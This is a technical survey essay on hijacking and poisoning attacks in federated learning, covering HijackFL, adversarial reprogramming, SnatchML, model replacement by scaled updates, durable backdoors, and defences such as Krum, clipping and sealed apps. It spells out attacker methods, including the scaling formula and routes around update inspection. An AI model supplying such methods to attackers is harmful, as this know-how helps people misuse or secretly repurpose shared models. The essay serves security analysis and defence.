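Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, tried to explain transfer mathematically. In their analysis, the attacker and the victim are both clients, and each uses its own locally trained model. The models are trained with FedProx, a version of federated learning that penalises a local model for moving far from the global one.

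Their theorem bounds how much the loss on an adversarial example can differ between the attacker's model and the victim's. This loss is high when a model gives the correct class a low probability.

The proof begins by assuming that a small change in parameters causes at most a proportionate change in loss:

|loss on A − loss on V| ≤ ι × ‖w_A − w_V‖

Here w_A and w_V are the parameters of the attacker's and the victim's models, the double bars stand for the distance between them, and ι (iota) is a constant. The rest of the proof limits this distance. Both clients start the round from the same global model, so the distance is initially 0. At each step of local training, it can grow for two reasons. The clients may have different proportions of each class, which pulls their models in different directions, and any distance already present may be magnified. After m steps,

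‖w_A − w_V‖ ≤ η × D × (G₁ + bG₂ + … + bᵐ⁻¹Gₘ)

Here η is the clients' learning rate, D is the difference between their class proportions, b is the magnifying factor, and each G is the largest gradient on the attacker's model at one training step. Two clients' models can differ more when the clients hold different mixtures of classes, train for more steps between rounds or take larger steps.

There is a mistake in how the theorem defines D. As printed, it adds up the differences over all classes and takes the size only of the total. Suppose that the attacker has only photographs of cats and the victim only photographs of dogs. The difference is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, so the total is 0. This happens for any two clients, because each client's proportions add up to 1. Since D multiplies everything else in the derivation, the bound would then imply that all clients always have identical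 models. (The final statement of the theorem also has a plus sign where the derivation has a multiplication.)

Taking the size of each difference before adding gives the sensible answer for the cats and dogs, D = 2. Xiong and colleagues measured the difference this way in their experiments, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. Even the corrected bound accounts only for class proportions. Two clients who each have half cats and half dogs get D = 0, although they have different photographs and their local models will differ.

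An upper limit on the gap also does not guarantee that an attack transfers unless the limit is small enough. Suppose an adversarial example has a loss of 3 on the attacker's model, which means the model gives the correct class a probability of about 5%. If the gap can be at most 0.5, the victim's model has a loss of at least 2.5 and gives the correct class a probability of at most about 8%. In a ten-class model, some other class must then score higher, so the attack succeeds. If the gap can be as large as 5, the victim's loss could be close to 0 and its answer correct. Xiong and colleagues do not calculate the bound for any of their trained networks, so we cannot tell from the theorem alone whether an attack on those networks will transfer.

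Their experiments support the general idea. Attack success fell as the distance between two models' parameters grew. The gap in loss grew with the difference in class proportions, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. But the attacks still worked when clients had very uneven data, reducing the accuracy of undefended models on adversarial examples to below 1%.

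The opening inequality in the HijackFL proof is more useful here than the finished theorem because it applies to any two models, including an old copy and the final version. The theorem requires both models to have started from the same global model in the same round, which is not the case when a cloak is computed at round 150 and used after round 200. The inequality also gives a formal reason why convergence matters, since the less the parameters move after the attacker's last copy, the less the loss on a given input can change.

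### Causing mistakes and running a second task

All these studies of federated adversarial examples measure misclassification, not success at a new task. An attack that made the model label every non-frog photograph "frog" would score 100%, but a hijacker could not use it to tell a 3 from an 8.

HijackFL has to force particular answers, which *Everywhere Attack* (2025) notes is harder than causing just any mistake. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that most attacks almost never transferred a chosen label when they could change each colour value by no more than about 4 out of 255. The 99.83% transfer rate between federated models therefore doesn't show how often a cloak will work.

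However, a HijackFL attacker can change the image much more. Blending the image and the cloak at equal weight can change a colour value by up to 127.5, about sixteen times the limit Li, Gao and Wang used. The attacker also has a copy of the model from the target's own training run. It is unclear how much each advantage contributes, because nobody appears to have computed cloaks on a separately trained surrogate and tried them on a federated model. If such cloaks worked, an outsider could carry out the attack without joining the training.

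The published results also don't show how much success HijackFL loses in transfer, because Li and colleagues report how well the cloaks from round 150 worked on the final model but not on the copy from round 150. The 59.03% success rate for digits on MobileNet-V2 could mean that the cloaks worked poorly from the start, or that they worked well at first and the next 50 rounds made them less effective. An attacker could fix the second problem by using a later copy, but fixing the first would require a better way of computing cloaks.

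## Repurposing a model with no part in its training

A HijackFL attacker joins the training to get a copy of the model. Other researchers have repurposed models they did not help train, either by adding one learned pattern to every input or by leaving the inputs unchanged and reinterpreting the outputs.

### One pattern for every input

In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker learns a single pattern, called the adversarial program, adds it to every input and treats the model's answers as labels for a different task. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced the attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), using six networks trained on ImageNet to sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

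The simplest task was counting white squares in an image. Each image measured 36 by 36 pixels and contained between one and ten squares. It sat in the middle of a 299 by 299 image, and the program filled the frame around it with about 264,000 colour values. The first ten ImageNet classes stood for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

The attacker finds the program by adjusting the frame to minimise −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the class standing for the correct answer. A HijackFL attacker uses the same quantity to find its anchors. Elsayed and colleagues added a penalty on large values. Once the frame is finished, the attacker only has to paste each new image into it.

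It may seem odd that adding the same thing to every input could give a model a new task. Take a toy network with three inputs: two pixels a and b, each either 0 (dark) or 1 (bright), and a third value p that serves as the program. The network computes

score = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b + p)

and answers "ostrich" if the score is above 0.5 and "tench" otherwise.

| Bright pixels | Score with p = 0 | Score with p = −1 |
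|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | −1 | 1 |
| Both | −2 | 0 |

With p = 0, the network always outputs "tench". With p = −1, it outputs "ostrich" when exactly one pixel is bright, so the attacker can read "ostrich" as "the pixels differ". The program works by changing when the second ReLU switches on.

Elsayed and colleagues point out that this could not happen in a purely linear model, where the program would add the same amount to the score of every image. The program could make one answer more common but could not change how the model responds to the attacker's pixels.

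Across the six ImageNet networks, the reprogrammed models achieved these accuracies:

| New task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.63% | 99.99% |
| MNIST digits | 94.96% | 97.53% |
| MNIST digits with shuffled pixels | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.58% | 69.11% |
| MNIST digits, untrained networks | 10.32% | 93.25% |

Shuffling the pixels removed any resemblance between a digit and a photograph but hardly changed accuracy, so the attack does not depend on the two tasks looking alike. A seventh network, trained with a common defence against adversarial examples called adversarial training, still reached 97.52% accuracy on ordinary digits. Elsayed and colleagues also hid a shuffled digit and its program inside an ordinary photograph, though this lowered accuracy.

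Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, removed the earlier requirement for full access to a network's parameters. Their attacker sees only the model's outputs and estimates which way to adjust the program by trying small changes and comparing the results. Their method also lets several original classes stand for one new class. On three medical tasks with little data, it worked about as well as the version with full access. Tsai, Chen and Ho also reprogrammed commercial image-classification services at a cost they describe as affordable. Learning the program this way takes many related queries, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) examined whether a defence could exploit that.

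### When reprogramming works

In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) could not reprogram a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits to read MNIST digits, however much tuning they tried. They had expected this to be easier than reprogramming an ImageNet model because both tasks involve digits.

Their explanation starts from the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each pixel. One program has to serve every image, so only the average gradient g matters. If brightening a pixel helps the model read a 3 and harms its reading of an 8 by the same amount, the two effects cancel and the pixel is useless. When each pixel of the program can move by at most 1 in either direction, the estimated change in loss is

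−(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

where d is the number of values the attacker controls. Reprogramming should therefore work better when different images need similar changes and when the program has more pixels. An ImageNet model gives the attacker over 49,000 pixels around a 28 by 28 digit.

The formula treats the network as linear, although programs are large and reprogramming needs non-linearity, so it is a rough guide at best. (Zheng and colleagues also claim that gradients at right angles to each other are enough for perfect alignment on their measure. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are a counterexample, since they are at right angles but score only 0.5 out of 1.)

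Englert and Lazić (2022) object in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* that, in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, success correlated significantly with alignment only when alignment was measured after reprogramming, not before. A measurement taken afterwards is of little use for predicting which models are vulnerable.

Englert and Lazić asked instead whether an attacker can reprogram a model that has had no training. They proved that an attacker can reprogram two-layer ReLU networks with random parameters to reach almost any accuracy on certain simple two-class tasks, provided that the input is large and the network has no more units than inputs. The program pushes the units that hurt performance on the new task so far below zero that their ReLUs return 0, and leaves alone the units that happen to help.

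Englert and Lazić also proved that training can prevent this. On certain neatly separated datasets, very long training makes every active unit respond to one of just two patterns, which leaves the attacker little variety to choose from. For some new tasks, no program then does better than guessing. The proof assumes that the attacker fixes the class mapping before knowing the task, so an attacker who matched classes afterwards, as HijackFL does, might avoid the problem. Englert and Lazić left for future work whether long training has this effect in practice.

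Englert and Lazić's experiments explain at least part of why untrained networks did poorly in Elsayed and colleagues' work. Modern image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a sensible range, but under the default settings these layers have no effect until training begins. Englert and Lazić chose the layers' settings using a batch of 50 random images and left everything else random. The reprogrammed networks classified between 72.0% and 91.8% of MNIST digits correctly, depending on the network's design.

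### How different HijackFL is

Li and colleagues distinguish HijackFL from reprogramming by the access it needs and by its use of a separate pattern for each class. The two also differ in how many queries they need:

| Attack | Access needed to make the patterns | Patterns | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | The target's parameters | One | One |
| Tsai and colleagues | The target's outputs, over many queries | One | One |
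| HijackFL | An earlier version's parameters | One per hijacking class | One per hijacking class |

In federated learning, a client has full access to every version of the global model it receives, although Li and colleagues call full access to the target unrealistic. The client could learn a program on its latest copy and rely on it transferring to the target, as it does with cloaks, but with only one query per image.

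Using one pattern per class also seems to differ only in degree from earlier reprogramming attacks. Each cloak turns the model into a detector for one digit, which amounts to reprogramming it for a two-class task. HijackFL in effect runs nine or ten of these small attacks and combines their outputs.

Li and colleagues' main evidence against using a single pattern is their own test, in which one cloak for all classes did little better than guessing. But Englert and Lazić blended one pattern into every digit with the same weighted average that HijackFL uses, and it worked even on untrained networks. Their conditions were much more favourable. Most of their patterns had 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many as HijackFL's cloaks, and they adjusted them over 24,000 steps (20 passes through 60,000 digits in batches of 50), compared with 100 in HijackFL. They also gave the digit only about 5% of the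 weight, compared with 50% in HijackFL.

HijackFL's single cloak may therefore have failed because it was too small, because it was too weak next to the digit, or because the search was too short. Separate cloaks may well be necessary on images of 32 by 32 pixels, but nobody appears to have tested this by running a full reprogramming attack on the same federated models.

### Reading a second answer from the scores

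Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *SnatchML*, described an attack that changes neither the model nor the input. The attacker collects at least one reference image for each class of its own task, runs the references through the model and stores the outputs. It then runs a new image through the model and gives it the label of the reference with the closest output:

choose the reference i that minimises Dist(Z(xᵢ), Z(x))

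Here x is the new image, xᵢ is a reference image, and Dist is a measure such as straight-line distance. In the weaker version of the attack, Z is the model's raw class scores (logits). In the stronger version, the attacker can see inside the model and uses its features as Z instead.

Suppose a model recognises three emotions and the attacker wants to identify four people. (The numbers are invented.)

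| Image | Happy | Sad | Angry | Distance from the new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | |
| Anna | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 4.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.59 |
| Carla | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| Dev | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.47 |

The model labels every image "happy", but the new image's scores are closest to Anna's, so the attacker concludes that it shows Anna. The attacker doesn't have to match each original class to a new one, so scores for three emotions can be enough to tell four people apart. If the service returned only the label "happy", all four people would match equally well. Ghorbel and colleagues confirmed on an ImageNet model that the attack improved as they used more of the highest scores, although most of the gain came from the top 100 of the 1,000 scores.

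They also consider owners who misuse their own models. A company might buy an emotion-recognition model from a reputable supplier for its security cameras, then use the outputs to track members of a minority. An inspector who examined the model and the video would find nothing altered.

### Identifying people with an emotion model

Ghorbel and colleagues trained four networks to recognise emotions on CK+, a dataset of facial expressions, and used them to identify people. In the first test, the networks had to identify 85 people who had also appeared in the training data, though in different images. A small convolutional network named the right person more than 40% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random guessing. A model trained openly on both tasks reached up to 98%.

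The second test used the Olivetti dataset, 400 photographs of 40 people who were not in the training data. The small network and a ResNet-9 were both right more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. MobileNet and a vision transformer did worse in both tests. In the first test, their top five predictions included the right person at most about 30% of the time on average.

These headline figures may be optimistic. When Ghorbel and colleagues later tested a defence, they reported that the undefended small network reached 29.8% with scores and 32.9% with features in the first test, and 31.9% and 56.4% on Olivetti. They do not explain the difference, but even the lower figures are far above chance.

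Results for other personal attributes varied. A ResNet-9 trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays distinguished viral from bacterial infections with up to 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained to estimate age or ethnicity predicted gender with only 53% to 63% accuracy.

The attack also worked on tasks unrelated to the original. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs gave these results:

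| Hijacking task | With features | With scores | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 93% | 91% | 10% |
| Olivetti faces | 91% | 87% | 2.5% |
| CK+ identities | 65% | 63% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 23% | 20% | 1% |

Using features instead of class scores helped much more when the original task had few classes. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack identified 94% of Olivetti faces from the features, compared with 64% from the ten class scores.

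SnatchML has no fixed limit on the number of hijacking classes, though more classes make the task harder. Ghorbel and colleagues trained models to recognise two to ten different digits, then used them to identify 4 to 40 people. Accuracy generally fell as the number of people per digit rose, but one ResNet-9 still exceeded 80% with five times as many people as digits.

### How much the model contributes

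Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that the attack works because models are over-parameterised, meaning they have more parameters than their task requires. An emotion model with spare capacity might also learn to represent glasses or face shape, which help to identify people. In one example, a photograph of someone wearing glasses mostly matched references of other people wearing glasses.

To test this, the researchers varied the width of the networks from 0.25 to 2.5 times the original. Wider networks were generally easier to hijack, but the gains were modest. The small network in the first test gained about 13% before levelling off, and MobileNet gained at most 6%.

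For unrelated tasks, a second explanation is that even a network with random parameters tends to keep similar images close together, so comparing its outputs roughly compares the images themselves. This could also explain the effect of width, since a wider random network has more features and may preserve distances better. The width experiment therefore does not distinguish between the two explanations.

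The results for an untrained network favour the second explanation, at least for identifying people. With random parameters, the small network identified 67% of people in CK+ from its features, more than the 40% or so reported for the same design after training on emotions. (The table's column headings label the network as trained on CK+, but according to the caption and the text it was random, and its accuracy of only 48% on emotions also suggests that it was untrained.) If an untrained network does this well, the emotion model's success is weak evidence that it learned to recognise people.

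Ghorbel and colleagues compare the attack with random guessing and with models trained for the hijacking task, but these comparisons don't show how much the hijacked model contributes. Comparing raw pixels without any model would be a useful control. If the hijacked model contributes very little, the attacker gains hardly anything from the parasitic computing. The accountability risk would remain, because the owner's model would still be part of a system that identifies people.

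### What a federated client could do

Ghorbel and colleagues did not test SnatchML on federated models, so its use there is an inference. The stronger version needs the model's features, which any client in horizontal federated learning can extract if it holds a readable copy of the global model. The client could then compare features on its own computer. It would have to use its own computing power, but it would send the owner no queries and leave no trace at the deployed service. Clients that receive only an encrypted or sealed model could not extract the features this way.

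Any customer of the owner's service, including a client that preferred to use it, could run the weaker version if the service returned scores for all classes. They would not depend on transfer, because they could send the reference images to the final model and store its current outputs. If the owner updated the model, they could send the images again, whereas a HijackFL attacker might need a new copy of the model to recompute its cloaks. Federated training seems unlikely to prevent this, given that the attack works even on random networks, but someone should test it.

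Clients also hold part of the training data, and that alone can be enough for a different kind of attack. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) describes one called CleanSheet. The attacker knows some of the target model's training data but doesn't alter it and has no access to the model. The attacker trains several substitute models on that data and uses the features that most strongly identify one class to search for a trigger that makes all of them choose that class. On separately trained models, the trigger worked an average of 97.5% of the time for CIFAR-100 and 70.3% for ImageNet. Ge and colleagues call this hijacking, but it doesn't give the model a second task. It is closer to a backdoor attack that works without changing the model.

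## Why poisoned updates can be noticed and honest ones cannot

A hijacker who poisons a federated model has to change its parameters, and those changes reach the server in an update. The server can check that update for signs of poisoning, even if attackers have become good at hiding them. HijackFL sends only honest updates, so they contain no sign of the attack.

### Disguising a second task as training data

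The simplest way to hijack a model by poisoning is to label each digit image with the photograph class that stands for it and add the images to the training set. Anyone who looked through the data would notice thousands of handwritten digits among the photographs. Salem and colleagues therefore built a network called the Camouflager, which redraws each digit to look like a photograph.

The Camouflager takes a digit, x_h, and an ordinary photograph, x_o. Two encoders each compress one image into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the combined lists into a new image, x_c. The attacker trains all three parts to make this quantity small:

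‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, and F is the feature extractor of a ready-made network, since the attacker is not assumed to have the target model. The first term makes the new image look like the photograph, and the second gives it the features of the digit. HijackFL does almost the opposite, giving a digit the features of a photograph with little constraint on how the result looks. Salem and colleagues can keep the digit's features because the poisoned training teaches the target model to link them to the label the attacker wants.

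The disguise reduced the average distance from a digit to the nearest photograph from 0.93 to 0.51, a drop of about 45%. Salem and colleagues report the drop as 82%, which is how much further away the undisguised digits were. Some unnatural marks remained visible in the disguised digits. The hijacked model classified undisguised digits no better than chance, so an owner who happened to try a few would not discover the second task.

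Celebrity portraits were harder to hide among CIFAR-10 photographs because the two kinds of image are more alike. Salem and colleagues added a third term that pushes the features of the new image away from those of the photograph. This raised accuracy on the portrait task from 65.7% to 73.7%, compared with 80.0% for undisguised portraits.

Later work extended the attack to other settings. Si and colleagues (2023) applied it to models that generate text, again using a separate model to disguise the poisoned data, as Li and colleagues describe. He and colleagues did not disguise the data, because their attacker runs the whole training and has nobody to hide it from. The attacker alternates between training on the original task and the hijacking task, and learns one noise pattern to add to every hijacking image. When they hijacked a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST to read house numbers, it reached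 94.67% of the accuracy of a model trained only on house numbers. It still reached 92.23% without the noise and the extra output layer, so most of the success in this test came from controlling the training.

Unlike these attackers, a federated client has to hide the effect of the digits on its update. Disguising the digits themselves would hide nothing from the server, which never sees the client's data.

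The client also has much less influence. The smallest amount of poison for which Salem and colleagues report results was 10,000 digits, or 17% of the training set. In HijackFL's experiments, each of the 50 clients has 2% of the weight over the whole run, however many digits it trains on. (Where the server gives more weight to clients with more data, *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) points out, a malicious client could claim to have a larger dataset than it does.)

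### Multiplying an update by five

Model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced for backdoors, gets around the small weight of a single update. The attacker first trains a poisoned model X and then sends an update large enough for the average to land on X:

update = (n/η) × (X − G(t))

In HijackFL's experiments, n/η is 50/10, or 5. Suppose one parameter of the global model is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.80. The difference is 0.30, so the attacker sends 5 times that, or 1.50. Suppose the other four clients send 0.02, 0.01, 0.00 and −0.03, which add up to 0. The server multiplies the total of 1.50 by 0.2, which gives 0.30, and the parameter becomes 0.80. Without scaling, the attacker would have sent 0.30 and moved the parameter only to 0.56.

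This works best late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel out. The attacker also has to know or guess the server's settings, and Li and colleagues gave their poisoning attacker the exact values. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) derive the same attack in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, with n as the number of clients in the round and η = 1. With five clients per round, the factor is again 5, because each update has a weight of one fifth. They note that several attackers can share the scaling, so two in the same round would each need a factor of only 2.5.

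### What poisoning achieved in the HijackFL experiments

Li and colleagues adapted Salem and colleagues' method to federated learning in four ways. The attacker used either plain or disguised hijacking images, and sent the resulting update either unchanged or multiplied by five. The attack took place in round 150, the same round in which the HijackFL attacker computed its cloaks.

The global model's accuracy on its original task dipped at round 150, then recovered as honest updates arrived. A server that tested the model after every round could notice such a dip. By round 200, the four attacks had success rates of only 5 to 22%, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that the honest rounds had removed the hijack.

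Their own results complicate this explanation. For a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet-100, with traffic signs as the hijacking task, the final accuracy on the original task was:

| Attack | Final accuracy on the original task |
|---|---|
| None | 54.60% |
| Plain images | 53.44% |
| Disguised images | 53.28% |
| Plain images, update multiplied by five | 54.36% |
| Disguised images, update multiplied by five | 31.02% |

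In the last case, the model had not recovered after fifty further rounds. Poison from a single round could evidently do lasting damage, although it did not produce a working second task. In the other cases, accuracy ended up close to that of the clean model.

Li and colleagues report how well the poisoning attacks worked on the final model, but not immediately after round 150. We therefore cannot tell whether the hijack worked at first and then faded, or never worked at all. For the unscaled attacks, it is quite plausible that it never worked, since the attacker contributed a fifth of one round.

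### Whether poisoning had a fair chance

The attacker in this comparison poisoned the model once, and after that the server received only honest updates. But an attacker could try more than once, since a client that joins one round in ten would join about 20 of the 200 rounds, including about 5 of the last 50.

The attacker could also attack later, so that fewer honest rounds follow. If each honest round undid 10% of what remained of the attacker's change, 0.5% would be left after fifty rounds, but 39% after nine. HijackFL also benefits from a later copy of the model, but starting early hurts it less because honest training does not specifically work against its cloaks.

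In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients could attack between rounds 2000 and 2100 of a run with no defence to plant a backdoor. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time over 900 rounds later, while most older attacks faded quickly. The method places the backdoor's features close to those of the class it imitates, so that honest training is less likely to remove them. HijackFL aligns features in a similar way, but it changes the images instead of the model.

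In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the malicious clients were removed after 400 rounds and training continued with honest ones. The paper's backdoor stayed highly accurate even though the server used FLAME, a defence that filters updates, while two older backdoors gradually declined. *DOPA* (2025) reports that a single malicious client was enough to plant a backdoor that had close to 100% success over 2,000 rounds under some defences and remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under a stricter one.

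Sparse, gradual poisoning can outlast constant poisoning. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), backdoors from continuous attacks fell below 25% accuracy within 53 rounds, whereas those from sparse, gradual attacks took 250 rounds. The backdoor from one sparse attack never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack. A backdoor that works a fifth of the time is weak, but its survival shows that averaging in honest updates cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor completely.

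None of these attacks taught a model a full second task, which probably requires changing the model more than a backdoor does. But Salem and colleagues' hijacked classifier learned both tasks almost perfectly, so limited network capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Li and colleagues showed that one malicious client failed to hijack a federated model with one round of data poisoning. Their claim that an attacker cannot hijack a federated model by data poisoning is therefore too strong. Nobody appears to have tested hijacking with repeated poisoning, several malicious clients or the newer methods for making backdoors last.

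### How robust aggregation handles a scaled update

A server that suspects poisoning can replace the plain average with a more cautious rule. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear combination of updates, including an average, can tolerate even one client that can send any update. As the model replacement example shows, the attacker only has to send a large enough number to outweigh the other clients.

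Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed as an alternative, gives each update a score based on its distance from the others:

score(i) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the m − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the update being scored, m is the number of updates and f is the number of malicious clients the server expects. With five updates and one expected attacker, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. In the earlier example, the update of 1.50 has a score of about 4.41, because its nearest neighbours are 0.02 and 0.01. The update of 0.01 has the lowest score, 0.0002, so the server uses only that update.

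The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops the most extreme values before averaging. Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens those whose overall length exceeds a limit. The example has only one parameter, so the rules give:

| Rule | What happens to the five updates | Combined update | New parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
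| Plain average | All count equally | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Krum | Only the lowest-scoring one counts | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Median | Only the middle one counts | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.50 and −0.03 drop out | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Norm clipping, limit 0.05 | 1.50 shrinks to 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

All four defences stop this crude attack, but each has a drawback. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) notes that Krum slows learning by using a single update per round and stops working when too many clients are malicious. The trimmed mean requires guessing how many attackers there are. Clipping limits what an attacker can do in one round, but the attacker can attack again in later rounds.

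### Why these rules cannot find a HijackFL client

A client's update depends on the global model it received, its data and the random choices made during training, such as the order of the images. Computing cloaks changes none of these. The attacker can even wait until it has sent its update before it starts. For any test that the server applies to updates,

P(flagged | the client computes cloaks) = P(flagged | the same client does not)

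A test that flagged half of all hijackers would also flag half of the innocent clients with the same kind of data. Li and colleagues say that detection during training is impossible, and this argument supports that claim for tests based on updates. They did not run any of these defences against HijackFL, but there would be little point in doing so.

The argument depends on the attacker having suitable data and actually training on it. Someone who joined only to obtain the model and had no photographs to train on would have to invent an update or copy an old one, which a server might detect.

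In the example, any of the four ordinary updates could have come from a HijackFL client. If that client sent 0.01, Krum would choose its update as the most trustworthy of the five. If it sent −0.03, the trimmed mean would discard the update, but the attacker would lose nothing, because it only needs to receive the model, not influence it. Norm clipping would also make no difference, since an honestly trained update has an ordinary length.

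Other defences use different signals:

**Trust scoring** uses data that the server holds to check clients. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own update. Other methods test each client's model on the server's data. A HijackFL client trains on the original task, so its update should point in a reasonable direction and its model should pass the test. Testing on digits would not help either, because the client's model treats digits exactly as any other client's model would.

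**Clustering** looks for groups of similar updates. FLAME groups updates by direction and rejects outliers. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually similar, assuming that attackers with a common goal push the model in the same direction. Ten HijackFL clients could share a goal and still send updates no more alike than those of other clients, because the goal doesn't affect training.

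**Update histories** can reveal a client that changes its behaviour. Shaaban and colleagues describe MUD-HoG, a method that tracks clients over many rounds and excludes those with malicious patterns. A HijackFL client behaves honestly in every round, so its history has no such pattern.

**Added noise** does not require the server to detect a suspicious update. The server slightly alters the global model at random to blur small changes that a poisoner may have planted. HijackFL plants no such changes, but the noise also alters the features that its cloaks rely on. If the server adds noise every round, the attacker receives a model that already contains some of it and can compute cloaks that account for it. Nobody appears to have measured how much the noise from later rounds would reduce the attack's success.

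García-Márquez and colleagues combine Krum with a blockchain. Separate groups of clients train competing models, and the system selects the one that is most accurate on a test dataset. They report that this protects against both backdoors and attacks that damage accuracy. A HijackFL client does not reduce its group's accuracy, and the attacker receives the selected model along with every other client.

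Some servers use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. This protects clients' privacy but makes Krum, clustering and most other inspection difficult. The server loses important evidence of poisoning but nothing that would help it detect HijackFL, because a HijackFL client sends honest updates. That client still receives the global model in readable form.

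### Poison that passes inspection

Servers cannot reliably catch poisoning, because recent attacks keep their updates close enough to honest ones to get past many of the same defences.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, strengthened existing attacks by concentrating the poison in a small part of the network and keeping the rest of the update close to normal. Their method got past eight defences, including FLTrust, FLAME, the median, the trimmed mean and a version of Krum that keeps several updates. On average, it more than doubled the model's error rate compared with the original attacks. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, argue more generally that an attacker can stay inside the region of updates that many defences treat as trustworthy and still push the model in a harmful direction.

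Malicious clients are even harder to detect when they coordinate. Shaaban and colleagues had a central attacker adjust the updates of many malicious clients before they reached the server. On MNIST, this reduced the global model's accuracy from 92.62% to 9.22%, even though the server was using the MUD-HoG defence. They also proposed a new defence that checks whether each client's update is consistent with its earlier ones. It identified the malicious clients, and the server then restored accuracy to about 90% using less than a twentieth of the resources needed for retraining.

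Most of these attacks aim to make the model worse, whereas a hijacker wants its accuracy to stay the same. The attacks' success therefore shows that filters can miss poisoned updates, but not that an update could carry a complete second task without standing out, which remains untested.

Still, a poisoned update has to differ from an honest one in some way that changes the model. The defence by Shaaban and colleagues shows that a server can find such differences even after an attack has defeated earlier methods. No improvement in inspecting updates would let the server detect HijackFL this way.

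### Keeping clients from reading the model

HijackFL requires a readable copy of the model. Since the server cannot recognise the attacker, it could try to keep such a copy from every client. Li, Gao and Wang give the example of Gboard, where an attacker would have to break into the app or intercept and decrypt its traffic with the server to read the model. They consider this much harder than behaving like an ordinary user.

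Sealing the app would also make model poisoning harder, because the user could not alter an update before the app sent it. It would not prevent data poisoning, because a keyboard has to learn from what people type and a malicious user can type anything.

The protection depends on the seal keeping the phone's owner from reading the model. The model has to run on the phone to train there, so its parameters are in the phone's memory at some point, and an attacker who owns the phone may be able to read them. Trusted hardware offers stronger protection by running the model in an isolated area of the processor that the phone's other software, and ideally its owner, cannot read. Every participating device would need this hardware, and the isolated area would have to be large and fast enough for training.

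Sealing also does not suit some organisations that use federated learning. A hospital or bank may want to run its own training software, inspect what that software does with confidential records and keep the finished model. A readable copy of the model may be its main reason for taking part.

Even if the app were perfectly sealed, an attacker would have other options. It could train a surrogate model on its own data and use that to make cloaks, though nobody appears to have tested this. The attacker could also learn a pattern from the model's outputs alone, as Tsai, Chen and Ho did with commercial image classifiers. This takes many trial queries, but if the sealed app gave detailed scores on the phone itself, the attacker could run them there and the server would receive none of them.

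Nobody appears to have tested sealed apps or trusted hardware against HijackFL. They would block the published attack, because it requires the attacker to compute gradients through the model's layers. How well they would stop an attacker who adapted to them is unknown.

### Changing the model after clients last see it

The owner could instead let clients read the model during training but deploy a different version, to try to make the attacker's last copy a poor guide to the final features.

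The model's owner could run the last rounds with a small group of trusted clients, so that the attacker has to work from an older copy. But once the model has converged, further rounds of the same training hardly change it, so the older copy would be almost the same as the final model. To make the two differ more, the owner would have to exclude the other clients early, and lose the benefit of their data, or change how the model is trained in the last rounds.

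The owner could also train the model further on their own data, but owners often choose federated learning because they have too little data. Replacing only the final layer would need less data, but would probably not help much, because the cloak gives a digit features similar to those of a ship. Any new final layer that uses these features to recognise ships would likely classify the cloaked digit as a ship too. To be effective, the owner's changes would have to include the feature extractor.

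The owner could also add random noise to the finished model. A little noise might have no effect, while a lot would harm the original task as well. No one knows whether a level in between would be useful.

An attacker could respond by saving several copies of the model and making a set of cloaks on each. After deployment, it could try the sets on a few labelled digits and use the one that worked best. If the owner sent the deployed version to the clients, as many federations would expect, the attacker could compute new cloaks. No published work has tested any of these changes against hijacking.

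For the model owner, the two approaches to hijacking compare as follows:

| | Hijacking by poisoning | Parameter-free hijacking with HijackFL |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The global model's parameters | Only the images sent to the deployed model |
| What the server sees in training | An altered update, which may be conspicuous or well hidden, and sometimes a dip in accuracy | An honest update and normal accuracy |
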